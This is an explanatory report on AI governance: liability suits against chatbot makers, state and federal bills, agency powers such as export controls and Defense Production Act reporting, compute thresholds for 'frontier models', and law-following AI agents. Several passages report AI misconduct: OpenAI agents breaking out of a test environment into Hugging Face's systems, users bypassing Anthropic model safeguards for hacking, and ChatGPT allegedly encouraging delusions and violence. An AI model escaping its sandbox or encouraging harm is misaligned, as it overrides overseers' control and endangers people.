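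A few cases involve victims who were not using the chatbot. In one, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a separate case about Soelberg's suicide to continue, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The same day, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked for about three weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Neither judge decided whether OpenAI was liable.

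The lawsuits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University most closely resemble the blackout case. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It later argued that it isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The victims and their families amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI again asked the federal court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

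A ruling for these families would help the power company's case on duty, foreseeability and perhaps product status, but it would leave other questions about a catastrophe open. These cases involve deaths and injuries, which tort law has always covered, and OpenAI can afford to pay the damages. Nobody is asking a court to sort out thousands of claims for lost business, award more than a developer owns, or punish one for a disaster that nearly happened. In many of the chatbot cases, the victim was also the user, so the family could often find the conversations on a phone or computer.

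Texas's attorney general sued OpenAI under a consumer protection statute rather than tort law, alleging that the company presented ChatGPT as safe despite knowing its dangers, according to The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026).

### What legislatures have tried to change

Legislators have tried several ways of changing these rules. The table compares the main ones.

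| Measure | Outcome | Main change to liability | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Penalties for failing to take reasonable care against mass harm | State attorney general |
| Rhode Island bill | Introduced in 2025 | Strict liability for some injuries to people not using the model | Injured people |
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | Introduced in 2025 | A federal claim based on product liability | Injured people |
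| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Easier proof of fault and causation | Injured people |
| California AB 316 | Enacted in 2025 | No defense that the AI acted autonomously | No new plaintiffs |
| California SB 243 | Enacted in 2025 | A new claim for certain injuries from companion chatbots | Injured users |
| California SB 813 | Signed, September 2026 | Voluntary audits count as evidence | No new plaintiffs |

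SB 1047 addressed catastrophes most directly. It covered only very expensive models and harms such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If such an attack caused a blackout, the state could have sought penalties, but the power company would have gained no new right to sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were.

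Some victims would not have to prove negligence under the Rhode Island bill, as Weil recommends. The AI LEAD Act would largely settle whether AI counts as a product nationwide, which Arnold asked Congress to do in 2023.

The European Commission's directive would have kept fault as the basis of liability. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that the Europeans later backed away from it. Victims in Europe still have the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and applies from December 2026.

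The two California laws from 2025 are narrower. Ramakrishnan says AB 316 prevents defendants from avoiding liability by blaming an AI system's autonomy. SB 243 responds to harms like those in *Garcia* and would not help the power company.

### What remains of SB 813's liability shield

California's SB 813 began as a safe harbor, which protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. In the version that the law firm Pillsbury described in April 2025, private organizations would have certified AI systems, giving developers a defense against certain civil claims. BillTrack50, whose summary matches this version, calls the protection a presumption of reasonable care, which a plaintiff could try to rebut.

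The law Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither protection. Its final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for approving independent auditors. Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit done to one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

In the blackout case, the developer could show the jury a favorable audit, and the power company could still win by showing that the auditors never tested for hacking. Courts already treat compliance with a standard in much the same way, so the new wording mainly makes it harder for a plaintiff to keep the audit out of the trial. The law also provides that failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability, but it doesn't bar a plaintiff from using that failure as evidence.

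### Objections to relying on liability

Fathom, the organization behind SB 813, argues that tort law is too slow and inexpert for AI. It imagines a juror deciding whether a company had behaved reasonably ten years earlier, when the field was new and messy. By then, the verdict would give developers little guidance. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that cases can take years or decades, and that most, like *Garcia*, settle before a court can clarify the law. Juries can hear from experts, but many leading researchers have close ties to AI companies.

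They reply that regulators also fall behind, while a court can consider each accident on its facts. AI companies may also find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. The objection seems stronger against using courts to set detailed rules than against using them to put pressure on developers, who can fear an expensive lawsuit without knowing exactly what standard the jury will apply.

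Another concern is that liability will discourage companies from releasing useful models, especially openly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches and social media all had some protection from lawsuits, though these examples don't show that the technologies would have failed without it. Ramakrishnan argues more precisely that strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm its model does to others but doesn't reward it for the benefits. A company might therefore withhold a model that helps thousands of organizations fix security flaws because a few criminals would misuse it. He prefers negligence partly because a jury can take those benefits into account.

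Arnold also noticed that if companies were liable for harm from stolen model weights but not from openly published ones, they could avoid liability by publishing their weights. The statement suggested making companies strictly liable in both cases, while letting them apply for a safe harbor or limiting the rule to the largest developers.

The case for a safe harbor is that companies need to know in advance what counts as reasonable care. But if meeting a standard protects developers completely, they have less reason to do more, and van der Merwe and colleagues fear that safety practices would stop improving while they are still immature. SB 813 avoids this danger by offering developers very little, so few of them may volunteer for audits.

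Liability can also make developers less willing to look for risks, because a record of a known danger helps plaintiffs prove negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require developers to look for risks or count doing so as evidence of care. Because of this problem, Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence law, concludes that liability alone is inadequate and that government or neutral experts must check developers' work before anything goes wrong. He concludes this even though California and New York passed laws on safety plans and incident reports in 2025.

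### Whether the scholarship reached the statute books

No published record links the wording of an enacted liability law to scholarship that Open Philanthropy funded. The closest match is AB 316. Two years before California enacted it, Arnold told the Senate that "The model did it" was an untenable defense, but the idea is simple enough that legislators could have reached it on their own.

LawAI's connection to SB 813 is less direct. In April 2025, LawAI sent comments, including some on liability and insurance, to the expert group advising Newsom on AI, and it says it was satisfied with the group's final report that June. According to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the law puts one of the group's main recommendations into effect. But the bill already existed in April, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses'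 *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as its source. LawAI's account of the model legislation it drafts does not name any bills.

Legal scholars may have more influence through judges. Courts often follow the American Law Institute's summaries of the law, and the institute has started a project on AI liability. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* names Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld of New York University as reporters, the scholars who draft the text.

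## Working out what existing agencies may do

Government agencies can act before anyone is hurt, but only within the powers that Congress has given them. To find out whether those powers already cover frontier AI, a legal researcher has to answer four questions:

1. Which statute grants the power, and to whom?
2. What limits does the text set, such as a purpose the power must serve?
3. What procedure must the agency follow? To make a binding rule, it usually has to publish a draft and consider public comments before issuing a final version.
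4. Who could sue, and how would a court read the statute?

### LawAI's survey

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, LawAI researchers Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) compared eleven groups of laws with a full licensing system, in which the government would track and license AI chips, the training of frontier models and their release. They concluded that existing law can't support such a system, and that a president should almost never create one without Congress. The survey does not appear in the records of Open Philanthropy's grants to LawAI.

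Bullock and colleagues deliberately included long shots. They estimated how likely the government was to use each power, but not how likely it was to win in court, which would depend on the details. The table covers the main candidates and adds one use from 2026.

| Power | What it allows | Weak point | Actual use on AI or related risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Collecting information, putting government contracts first, subsidizing production | Using it to restrict AI would be unprecedented | Survey of AI developers in 2024 |
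| Export controls | Requiring a license to send listed items abroad | Published software is generally exempt | Chip controls, and a 2026 letter to Anthropic |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocking or regulating deals that involve foreigners | Exempts "informational materials" | Proposed rule on foreign cloud customers, 2024 |
| Conditions on federal money | Writing safety terms into contracts | A company can refuse the money | Screening of DNA orders, 2024 |
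| Federal Trade Commission Act | Suing over unfair or deceptive practices, studying industries | Designed for consumer harm | Cases about fake accounts and exaggerated AI claims |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Closing or seizing some electronic devices in an emergency | May not cover data centers | None |

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. It lets the president make companies fill government orders first and appears to let him decide who gets scarce materials. In theory, the government could reserve chips for developers that meet its safety standards. But no president has allocated materials this way since the Cold War. Even during the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used its power over contracts to get more masks and ventilators made, not to restrict anything. Another section of the act protects companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that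 the president approves. Competing developers could use it to agree on safety standards, or even on a pause in training larger models.

The emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad. When President Biden ordered rules for cloud companies, he relied on an emergency declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. The proposed rule would have required the companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who might be training a dangerous model. It is unclear whether the government could use the same law to stop a company from sending model weights overseas, because a court might treat weights as exempt information.

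Section 606(c), from 1934, covers devices that emit radio waves and could help with navigation more than five miles away. Computers arguably qualify, but no president has used the section.

Export controls are faster and better tested. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of more than 3,000 controlled items. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public comment, as it did with some Nvidia chips in August 2022. When BIS restricted advanced chips that October, Nvidia redesigned its products to stay within the limits. A year later, BIS banned exports of the redesigned chips, effective within days.

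BIS would have more trouble stopping a developer from publishing a model. Its regulations generally exempt published software, and in the 1990s courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption code as violations of free speech. Bullock and colleagues think model weights may get less protection than source code, because people can't read them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue over "unfair" practices, meaning those likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. It has used this power to make companies improve their data security, and some settlements required companies to delete AI models built on illegally collected data. The FTC could try to use the same power against careless AI developers. But most of the data security cases ended in settlements, so they are little guide to whether a court would find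 the release of an unsafe model unfair. The survey also cites a view that the FTC's powers would be awkward to apply to dangers such as weapons development.

Other laws fit even less well. For instance, the biological weapons statute bans "knowingly" helping someone develop such a weapon, and a developer that releases a general-purpose model could deny knowing that anyone would use it for that purpose.

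CSET's *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* is more optimistic about existing powers, and argues that relying on them is the most effective approach, at least in the near term. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because CSET's paper discusses AI in general, while LawAI measures existing powers against a licensing system for frontier models. A regulator that already oversees medical devices or banks doesn't need a new statute to ask how an AI product in its field works.

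### The reporting duty under the Defense Production Act

President Biden's October 2023 executive order required Commerce to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training, security and safety test results. An executive order can only direct an agency to use powers it already has. The order didn't name the section of the Defense Production Act it relied on, but Commerce later pointed to section 705.

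Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as he thinks necessary or appropriate to carry out the act. An earlier order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department. This answers the first question fairly clearly.

The information must serve the act's purpose, national defense. Congress has expanded its definition of that term to cover energy, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Republican officials and libertarian groups objected that the act was for producing military goods in emergencies, not for supervising software companies in peacetime.

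In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024) replies that the text contains no such restriction. Presidents of both parties had used the act for other purposes, such as supplying natural gas to California during its 2000–2001 energy crisis. He concedes that the reporting duty was unusual, because Commerce had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of an industry, including one of AI in 1994, and now wanted reports indefinitely.

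Commerce also had to explain why it needed the answers. According to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, Commerce wanted to know whether the government should stimulate the development of models for defense. That is a good reason to ask about computing capacity but a weaker reason to ask for safety test results. To justify asking for the test results, Commerce argued that the military would come to depend on such models and needed them to be safe and reliable.

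Commerce began with a mandatory survey of selected companies in January 2024, without publishing a rule. It proposed a rule that September. A company planning a training run above a compute threshold within six months would have had to notify BIS every quarter. It would then have had 30 days to answer a set of questions and seven days to answer any follow-ups. BIS could have asked about topics beyond those listed, and companies that refused to answer would have faced civil or criminal penalties. A company that stopped such work would still have had to file for seven more quarters, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

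Probably only a developer covered by Commerce's reporting rule could have sued over it. In their public comments, Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly, and OpenAI wanted limits on what Commerce could collect and how it could use the information. Neither objected to mandatory reporting itself, and both had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, so Bullock thought a lawsuit unlikely.

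He also expected some version of the rule to take effect unless the next administration scrapped it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, while the rule was still a proposal, and no regular reporting duty ever took effect. Developers could go on sharing information voluntarily, and Commerce had whatever it had learned from the 2024 survey.

Section 705 survived the revocation because only Congress can repeal a statute, so a later president could order reporting again while the section is in force. It is not among the few permanent provisions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Most of the act expired on 30 September 2025, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Congress revived it that November and later extended it to September 2026, according to Taxpayers for Common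 Sense, so using section 705 after that date depends on another extension. The section on voluntary agreements is permanent, which gives companies' cooperation a firmer legal basis than mandatory reporting.

### Loper Bright and the major questions doctrine

Between the executive order and the proposed rule, the Supreme Court changed how judges review agencies. The case, *Loper Bright*, began when herring fishermen objected to paying for government observers on their boats. The fisheries agency had read an unclear statute as letting it charge them. Under a 1984 case, *Chevron*, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024.

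*What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock, 2024) explains the difference with a dispute about electric motors. Congress had let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and the department applied them to motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers argued that anything above one horsepower wasn't small. The court found the word ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won. Today a court would ask whether that reading was the best one, and the manufacturers would have a better chance.

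Judges may still give weight to an agency's reasoning if they find it persuasive. Lawyers call this *Skidmore* deference, after a 1944 case. An agency is less persuasive if it has changed its position.

The major questions doctrine applies to agency actions of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" to make power companies shift to cleaner sources of electricity. The Court said such a program needed "clear congressional authorization", and that the words "best system of emission reduction" were too vague to provide it. An agency needs the best reading of the statute under *Loper Bright*, and when the major questions doctrine applies, even a plausible reading may not be enough.

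A licensing system for frontier models would probably count as a major question, since it would let an agency decide whether some of the world's most valuable companies could release their products. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, argue that under the doctrine, licensing would require new legislation. A duty to answer quarterly questions costs much less and stops no one from training a model. Section 705 also expressly lets the president decide what information to collect, which should help under either doctrine.

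Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin (2024), in *After Chevron*, caution against overstating the effect of *Loper Bright*, and Crowell & Moring's *The Supreme Court's Double Hammer to Agencies* points out that *Chevron* had already been losing force for years.

### Drafting explicit powers, and the case for limits

Bullock wrote his analysis a month before the ruling and correctly expected the Court to abandon *Chevron*. He predicted fewer and less ambitious regulations, and thought AI regulation would suffer more than most. Judges know less about AI than specialists do, and Congress is slow to update statutes as the technology changes. Agencies would also have to rely on old wording, such as the FTC's "unfair or deceptive" test, which dates from 1938.

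His main remedy is for Congress to say explicitly which choices belong to the agency. If a statute regulates "frontier models" without defining them, a court will choose the best definition, but if the statute authorizes Commerce to define the term, the court will ask only whether Commerce stayed within its discretion. Commerce could then update the definition without returning to Congress. Congress could also tell judges to defer to an agency on particular provisions, though this would be more controversial.

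Clear wording should also help under the major questions doctrine. Cato Institute's *Responding to the New Major Questions Doctrine* describes it as a rule for interpreting statutes, not a ban on giving agencies important decisions. But the Constitution also limits how much lawmaking Congress can hand over, as McCarter & English's *The Loper Decision* notes, so a drafter would be wise to give Commerce some guidance, such as a list of the dangers a definition should address.

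Supporters of these court rulings think agencies should have less discretion. According to Bullock, Justice Neil Gorsuch believes that limiting agencies means smaller government, more economic growth and more individual freedom. NetChoice, a technology trade group, makes a democratic argument in *Privacy Bill Draft May Violate "Major Questions Doctrine"* that Congress, not agencies, should decide major questions about the economy. Unlike legislators, BIS staff can't be voted out if they impose a bad rule.

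The 2023 reporting duty offers some support for this view. One president created it and another canceled it 15 months later, without Congress voting on either decision. A statute would have been harder to reverse. But Congress often fails to act, and limiting agencies then means having no federal rule at all.

*Taking Legality Seriously* (2026) defends the concern about executive overreach behind the major questions doctrine and finds close equivalents in other countries' law. But it criticizes the Supreme Court for applying the doctrine inconsistently and without clear limits. An AI developer therefore cannot reliably predict whether a court would consider a particular rule "major".

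### Who can bind a developer in late 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government examine certain frontier models for up to 30 days before wider release. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*.

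Ten days later, Commerce used its export powers to impose a license requirement on Anthropic anyway. Its "is informed" letter required a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use the company's Mythos and Fable models. Commerce was reacting to reports that users could bypass safeguards and use the models for hacking. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans that quickly, so it disabled the models for everyone. On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5.

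In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown doubts parts of the legal basis for the controls. Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. It had also said in three published opinions that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access. Commerce cited a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but its letter covered foreigners everywhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Under *Skidmore*, the three earlier opinions would count against Commerce.

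Bullock and colleagues had expected new uses of export controls on AI and described these letters as a way to act immediately. They thought free speech would be the main legal problem, but Mayer Brown's objections are mostly about what counts as an export.

The letter also makes the June order look less voluntary, because developers now know what Commerce might do if they decline to cooperate. Conner, in *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026), called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and noted that the administration had not published its framework. The table separates what each body can compel from what it can only request.

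| Body | What it can compel | What depends on agreement or is in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce (BIS) | Licenses for chip exports | Its power over foreign access to models is in dispute |
| Federal Trade Commission | Answers to industry studies and, through lawsuits, an end to unfair or deceptive practices | It has no general power to license models |
| Committee on Foreign Investment | Reviews of foreign investments, which the president can block | It doesn't review models |
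| Justice Department | Compliance with existing laws, through the courts | Its new AI task force coordinates cases but adds no powers |
| Defense Department | Contractors' avoidance of a supplier it labels a risk | Anthropic has challenged its label in court |
| National Security Agency | Nothing from developers under the June order | Developers choose whether to submit models |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing | Developers agree to its tests |

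Commerce has continued to use its clearest power, issuing a rule in November 2026 to close a loophole in its controls on AI chips (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also part of Commerce, has a budget of only about $10 million, according to LawAI.

The White House has also obtained promises from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, under a September 2026 accord that is not legally binding. On 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). No agency can fine a company merely for missing these dates, but if a company falsely told customers it had met them, the FTC might be able to sue it for deception.

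LawAI wants reporting to be mandatory. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Mackenzie Arnold said at an event in August 2026 that voluntary reports had proven insufficient. LawAI quotes him calling for mandatory incident reports and a power to investigate serious incidents. A president could try to require some reports under section 705 while it is in force, but the next president could cancel that requirement as easily as Trump canceled Biden's.

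## Writing a rule for frontier AI developers

Anyone drafting a statute on frontier AI must decide which developers to cover, what to require of them, and whether any duty should fall on the AI system itself. Researchers at LawAI and GovAI have written about all three choices. Open Philanthropy's published grant records list none of the papers discussed here, so its funding is documented only for the institutes.

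### Defining a "frontier model"

A developer needs to know whether a law applies to it, preferably before it spends $100 million training a model. In *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024), Bullock and his LawAI colleagues explain why this is hard to arrange. Lawmakers want to cover dangerous models, but nobody can measure danger well, so they use a model's capabilities as a proxy. Capabilities are also hard to measure, so lawmakers use the amount of computing that went into training as a proxy for those.

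American export controls on supercomputers show how such a rule can fail. In the 1990s the rules defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls did little. LawAI uses the term "governance misspecification" for rules that drift away from their purpose like this.

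Small changes in wording can change which models a rule covers. In May 2024, California's SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, *or* any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much computing in 2024. The final version, which Governor Newsom vetoed, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train. Suppose a developer finds a better method and matches the performance of a 10²⁶-operation model with half as many operations. Only the May version would cover the new model. The final version would also exempt a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations if cheaper computing brought its cost down to $60 million. The final version was designed to avoid covering too much, but it was more likely than the May version to cover too little.

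A law could instead rely on direct tests for dangerous abilities. But nobody can run the tests until the model exists, which is too late for a rule about training, and two competent testers may disagree. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that such a law would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. Liability also gives them a reason not to look.

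A rule could also cover the models that regulators don't yet understand. The Toxic Substances Control Act treats chemicals this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the United States, and a company needs a license to make one that isn't on it. Similarly, a model would stop being "frontier" once regulators knew what it could do. This definition fits the purpose of the law better than a fixed number does, but a developer planning a new model could only guess how the regulator would classify it.

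Any definition will need updating. Even if a federal law explicitly lets an agency do this, as Bullock recommends, gathering public comments may take months or years.

### From parameters to operations

Most drafters have settled on a compute threshold. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, defend it as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a regulator's closer look. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, and a regulator can check it afterwards, for instance against the chip hours a cloud company billed. A compute threshold also spares small developers. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* makes the same point, noting that the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

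The usual estimate of the operations used in training is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but 38% of the 10²⁶ that American drafters prefer. To reach 10²⁶ with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

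The table also applies this estimate to "distillation", in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output. In this hypothetical case, Llama generates 12 trillion tokens to train a model with 30 billion parameters. Generating each token takes only two operations per parameter of Llama.

| Model | What the law counts | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Its training | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
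| Small model | Its own training | 6 × 30 billion × 12 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Small model | Its training and the writing of its data | The line above + 2 × 405 billion × 12 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

The EU counts the computing used to generate synthetic data, which would put the small model just over its threshold. If only the model's own training counted, it would fall far below the threshold, even though it may have learned much of what Llama can do. An early version of New York's RAISE Act addressed this by covering distilled copies of frontier models if the computing for them cost more than $5 million.

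Computing done after training is harder to include. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. If a model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of a 1,000-token answer, it uses about 100 times as much computing, and none of that counts toward a training threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

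Better methods also weaken the threshold. According to Pistillo and colleagues, improvements made after the main training run can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. A fivefold gain would make a model of Llama's size perform like one trained with 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations. They also cite estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with only 10²⁵ operations after about two and a half years. A legislature could allow for this by setting a lower threshold, but the rule would then cover more harmless models.

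Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, still prefer compute to the alternatives. They argue that when two models use the same amount of compute to answer a question, the one with more training compute usually does better. This is a good reason to rank models from the same period by training compute, but it doesn't show that 10²⁶ operations is a lasting boundary between safe and dangerous models.

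Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how regulators will have less warning of AI progress if it comes from methods other than training ever larger models. Such training takes scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, so a regulator can see who is doing it and roughly predict how capable the next model will be.

### Regulating the company instead

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this counting. Under their sample wording, a law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper.

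They compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal controls fail. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. Like a bank, an AI company can create risks that don't come from any single model. For example, spies might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the safety tests.

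A rule that covers the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software. If the law required a safety report for every new model, a company would have to decide whether each change had created one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report regularly on new capabilities and on its precautions, and also whenever it makes a decision that substantially raises the risk, whether or not it calls the result a new model.

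A company could try to avoid the rule by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already deal with this trick in banking, bankruptcy and labor law, and it would be easy to spot among the five to ten American companies at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that if dangerous abilities become cheap, companies well below the spending threshold will have them too. They admit they have no very good answer beyond strengthening critical infrastructure against attack.

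Spending, like compute, is only a proxy for danger. Arnold and Bernardo argue that the special problems of advanced AI come from the models, while the companies that build them vary widely. But a rule could use compute to decide which companies it covers and then regulate each company as a whole, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a sensible intermediate step. The counting problems would remain, but they would affect only whether a company is covered.

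### Standards, reports and licenses

GovAI's Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors set out what a law for frontier AI developers might require in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They identified three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after release, and models can spread quickly through theft or open publication.

Their proposal has three building blocks:

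- a process for developing safety standards, involving government, industry, academics and civil society
- registration and reporting, so that regulators know who is building what
- ways to make developers comply, from voluntary certification to fines and possibly licenses

They also suggested some initial standards. A developer would assess a model's risks before release and let outside experts examine it. The developer would decide whether and how to release the model based on the results, and would keep watching for new dangers afterwards.

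These blocks depend on one another. A regulator can't write sensible standards without knowing what developers are doing, and it can't enforce those standards without some power over developers who ignore them. But reporting can come first, because it is useful even while experts disagree about the right precautions. Licensing is harder to justify at that stage, since an official would have to refuse permission without an agreed test of safety.

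Schuett, Anderljung and three GovAI colleagues compared broad principles with specific rules in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). A legislature could require developers to "keep model weights secure", or it could specify that two employees must approve every attempt to copy them. The specific rule is easier to follow and enforce, but a company could obey it and still leave the weights open to theft by other means, and the rule may be out of date in a year. The broad principle covers those other means too, though the company may not know what the regulator expects.

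Schuett and his co-authors recommend starting with broad principles, supervising developers closely, and adding specific rules as safety practices mature. They assume that experts still understand the risks poorly and that developers are best placed to invent better precautions. Their advice would be much weaker for a risk with a well-tested remedy. It also depends on having a capable regulator. If the regulator's staff can't judge whether a developer's security is good enough, the developer will in practice decide what the principle means.

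That is one form of regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. In another, large companies might support expensive requirements because smaller rivals couldn't afford them. The 2023 paper was open to this suspicion because some of its authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Their expertise was useful, but their employers had a stake in who could get a license.

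The risk depends on the requirement. A licensing authority can keep new competitors out of the market, whereas a reporting duty that covers only the largest developers imposes costs on them but not on their smaller rivals. Reports could still be useless if a captured regulator lets the companies decide what goes in them, so the regulator needs its own technical staff and outside experts.

The problem becomes more serious if industry regulates itself. An article in *Lawfare* describes an organization that all frontier developers would have to join and whose rules would have the force of law. Companies could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The article argues that good governance rules and a supervisor can limit capture. But appeals do less to protect the public from weak rules than to protect members from harsh ones, because no member has a reason to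 challenge a rule for being too weak. The supervisor would therefore need the power to impose stricter rules.

Small developers might also face rules meant for the largest companies as computing gets cheaper. About 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027, and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030, according to a projection on JD Supra. The Center for Data Innovation calls covering too many models a "compliance tax" on developers whose products pose no catastrophic risk. Arnold and Bernardo suggest ways to spare such developers without raising the threshold for everyone. The law could exclude small businesses, require reports from them but not expensive tests, or release a model from some duties after months of safe use. Arnold and Bernardo would often exempt open models as well, but would let a regulator reconsider if those models began to add serious risk.

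### Duties on the system itself

All these rules apply to companies. LawAI's proposal for law-following AI would also put legal duties on AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. An agent could have these duties without having any rights. In their 2025 *Fordham Law Review* article, Cullen O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

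The case is strongest where governments have relied on people's refusal to follow illegal orders as a safeguard. An official who wants to spy illegally on opponents needs staff to do it, and some of them may refuse or tell a journalist. An AI agent that follows every instruction would remove that obstacle. Winter made this argument to the European Parliament and, according to LawAI, warned against "AI agents that blindly follow orders".

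Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating laws into computer code one at a time. O'Keefe and his co-authors point out that current models can already read laws and reason about them in ordinary language. That makes the proposal more practical, but a model that can explain a law may still break it while pursuing a goal. A legislature would need a way to test what agents do when breaking the law would help them finish a task.

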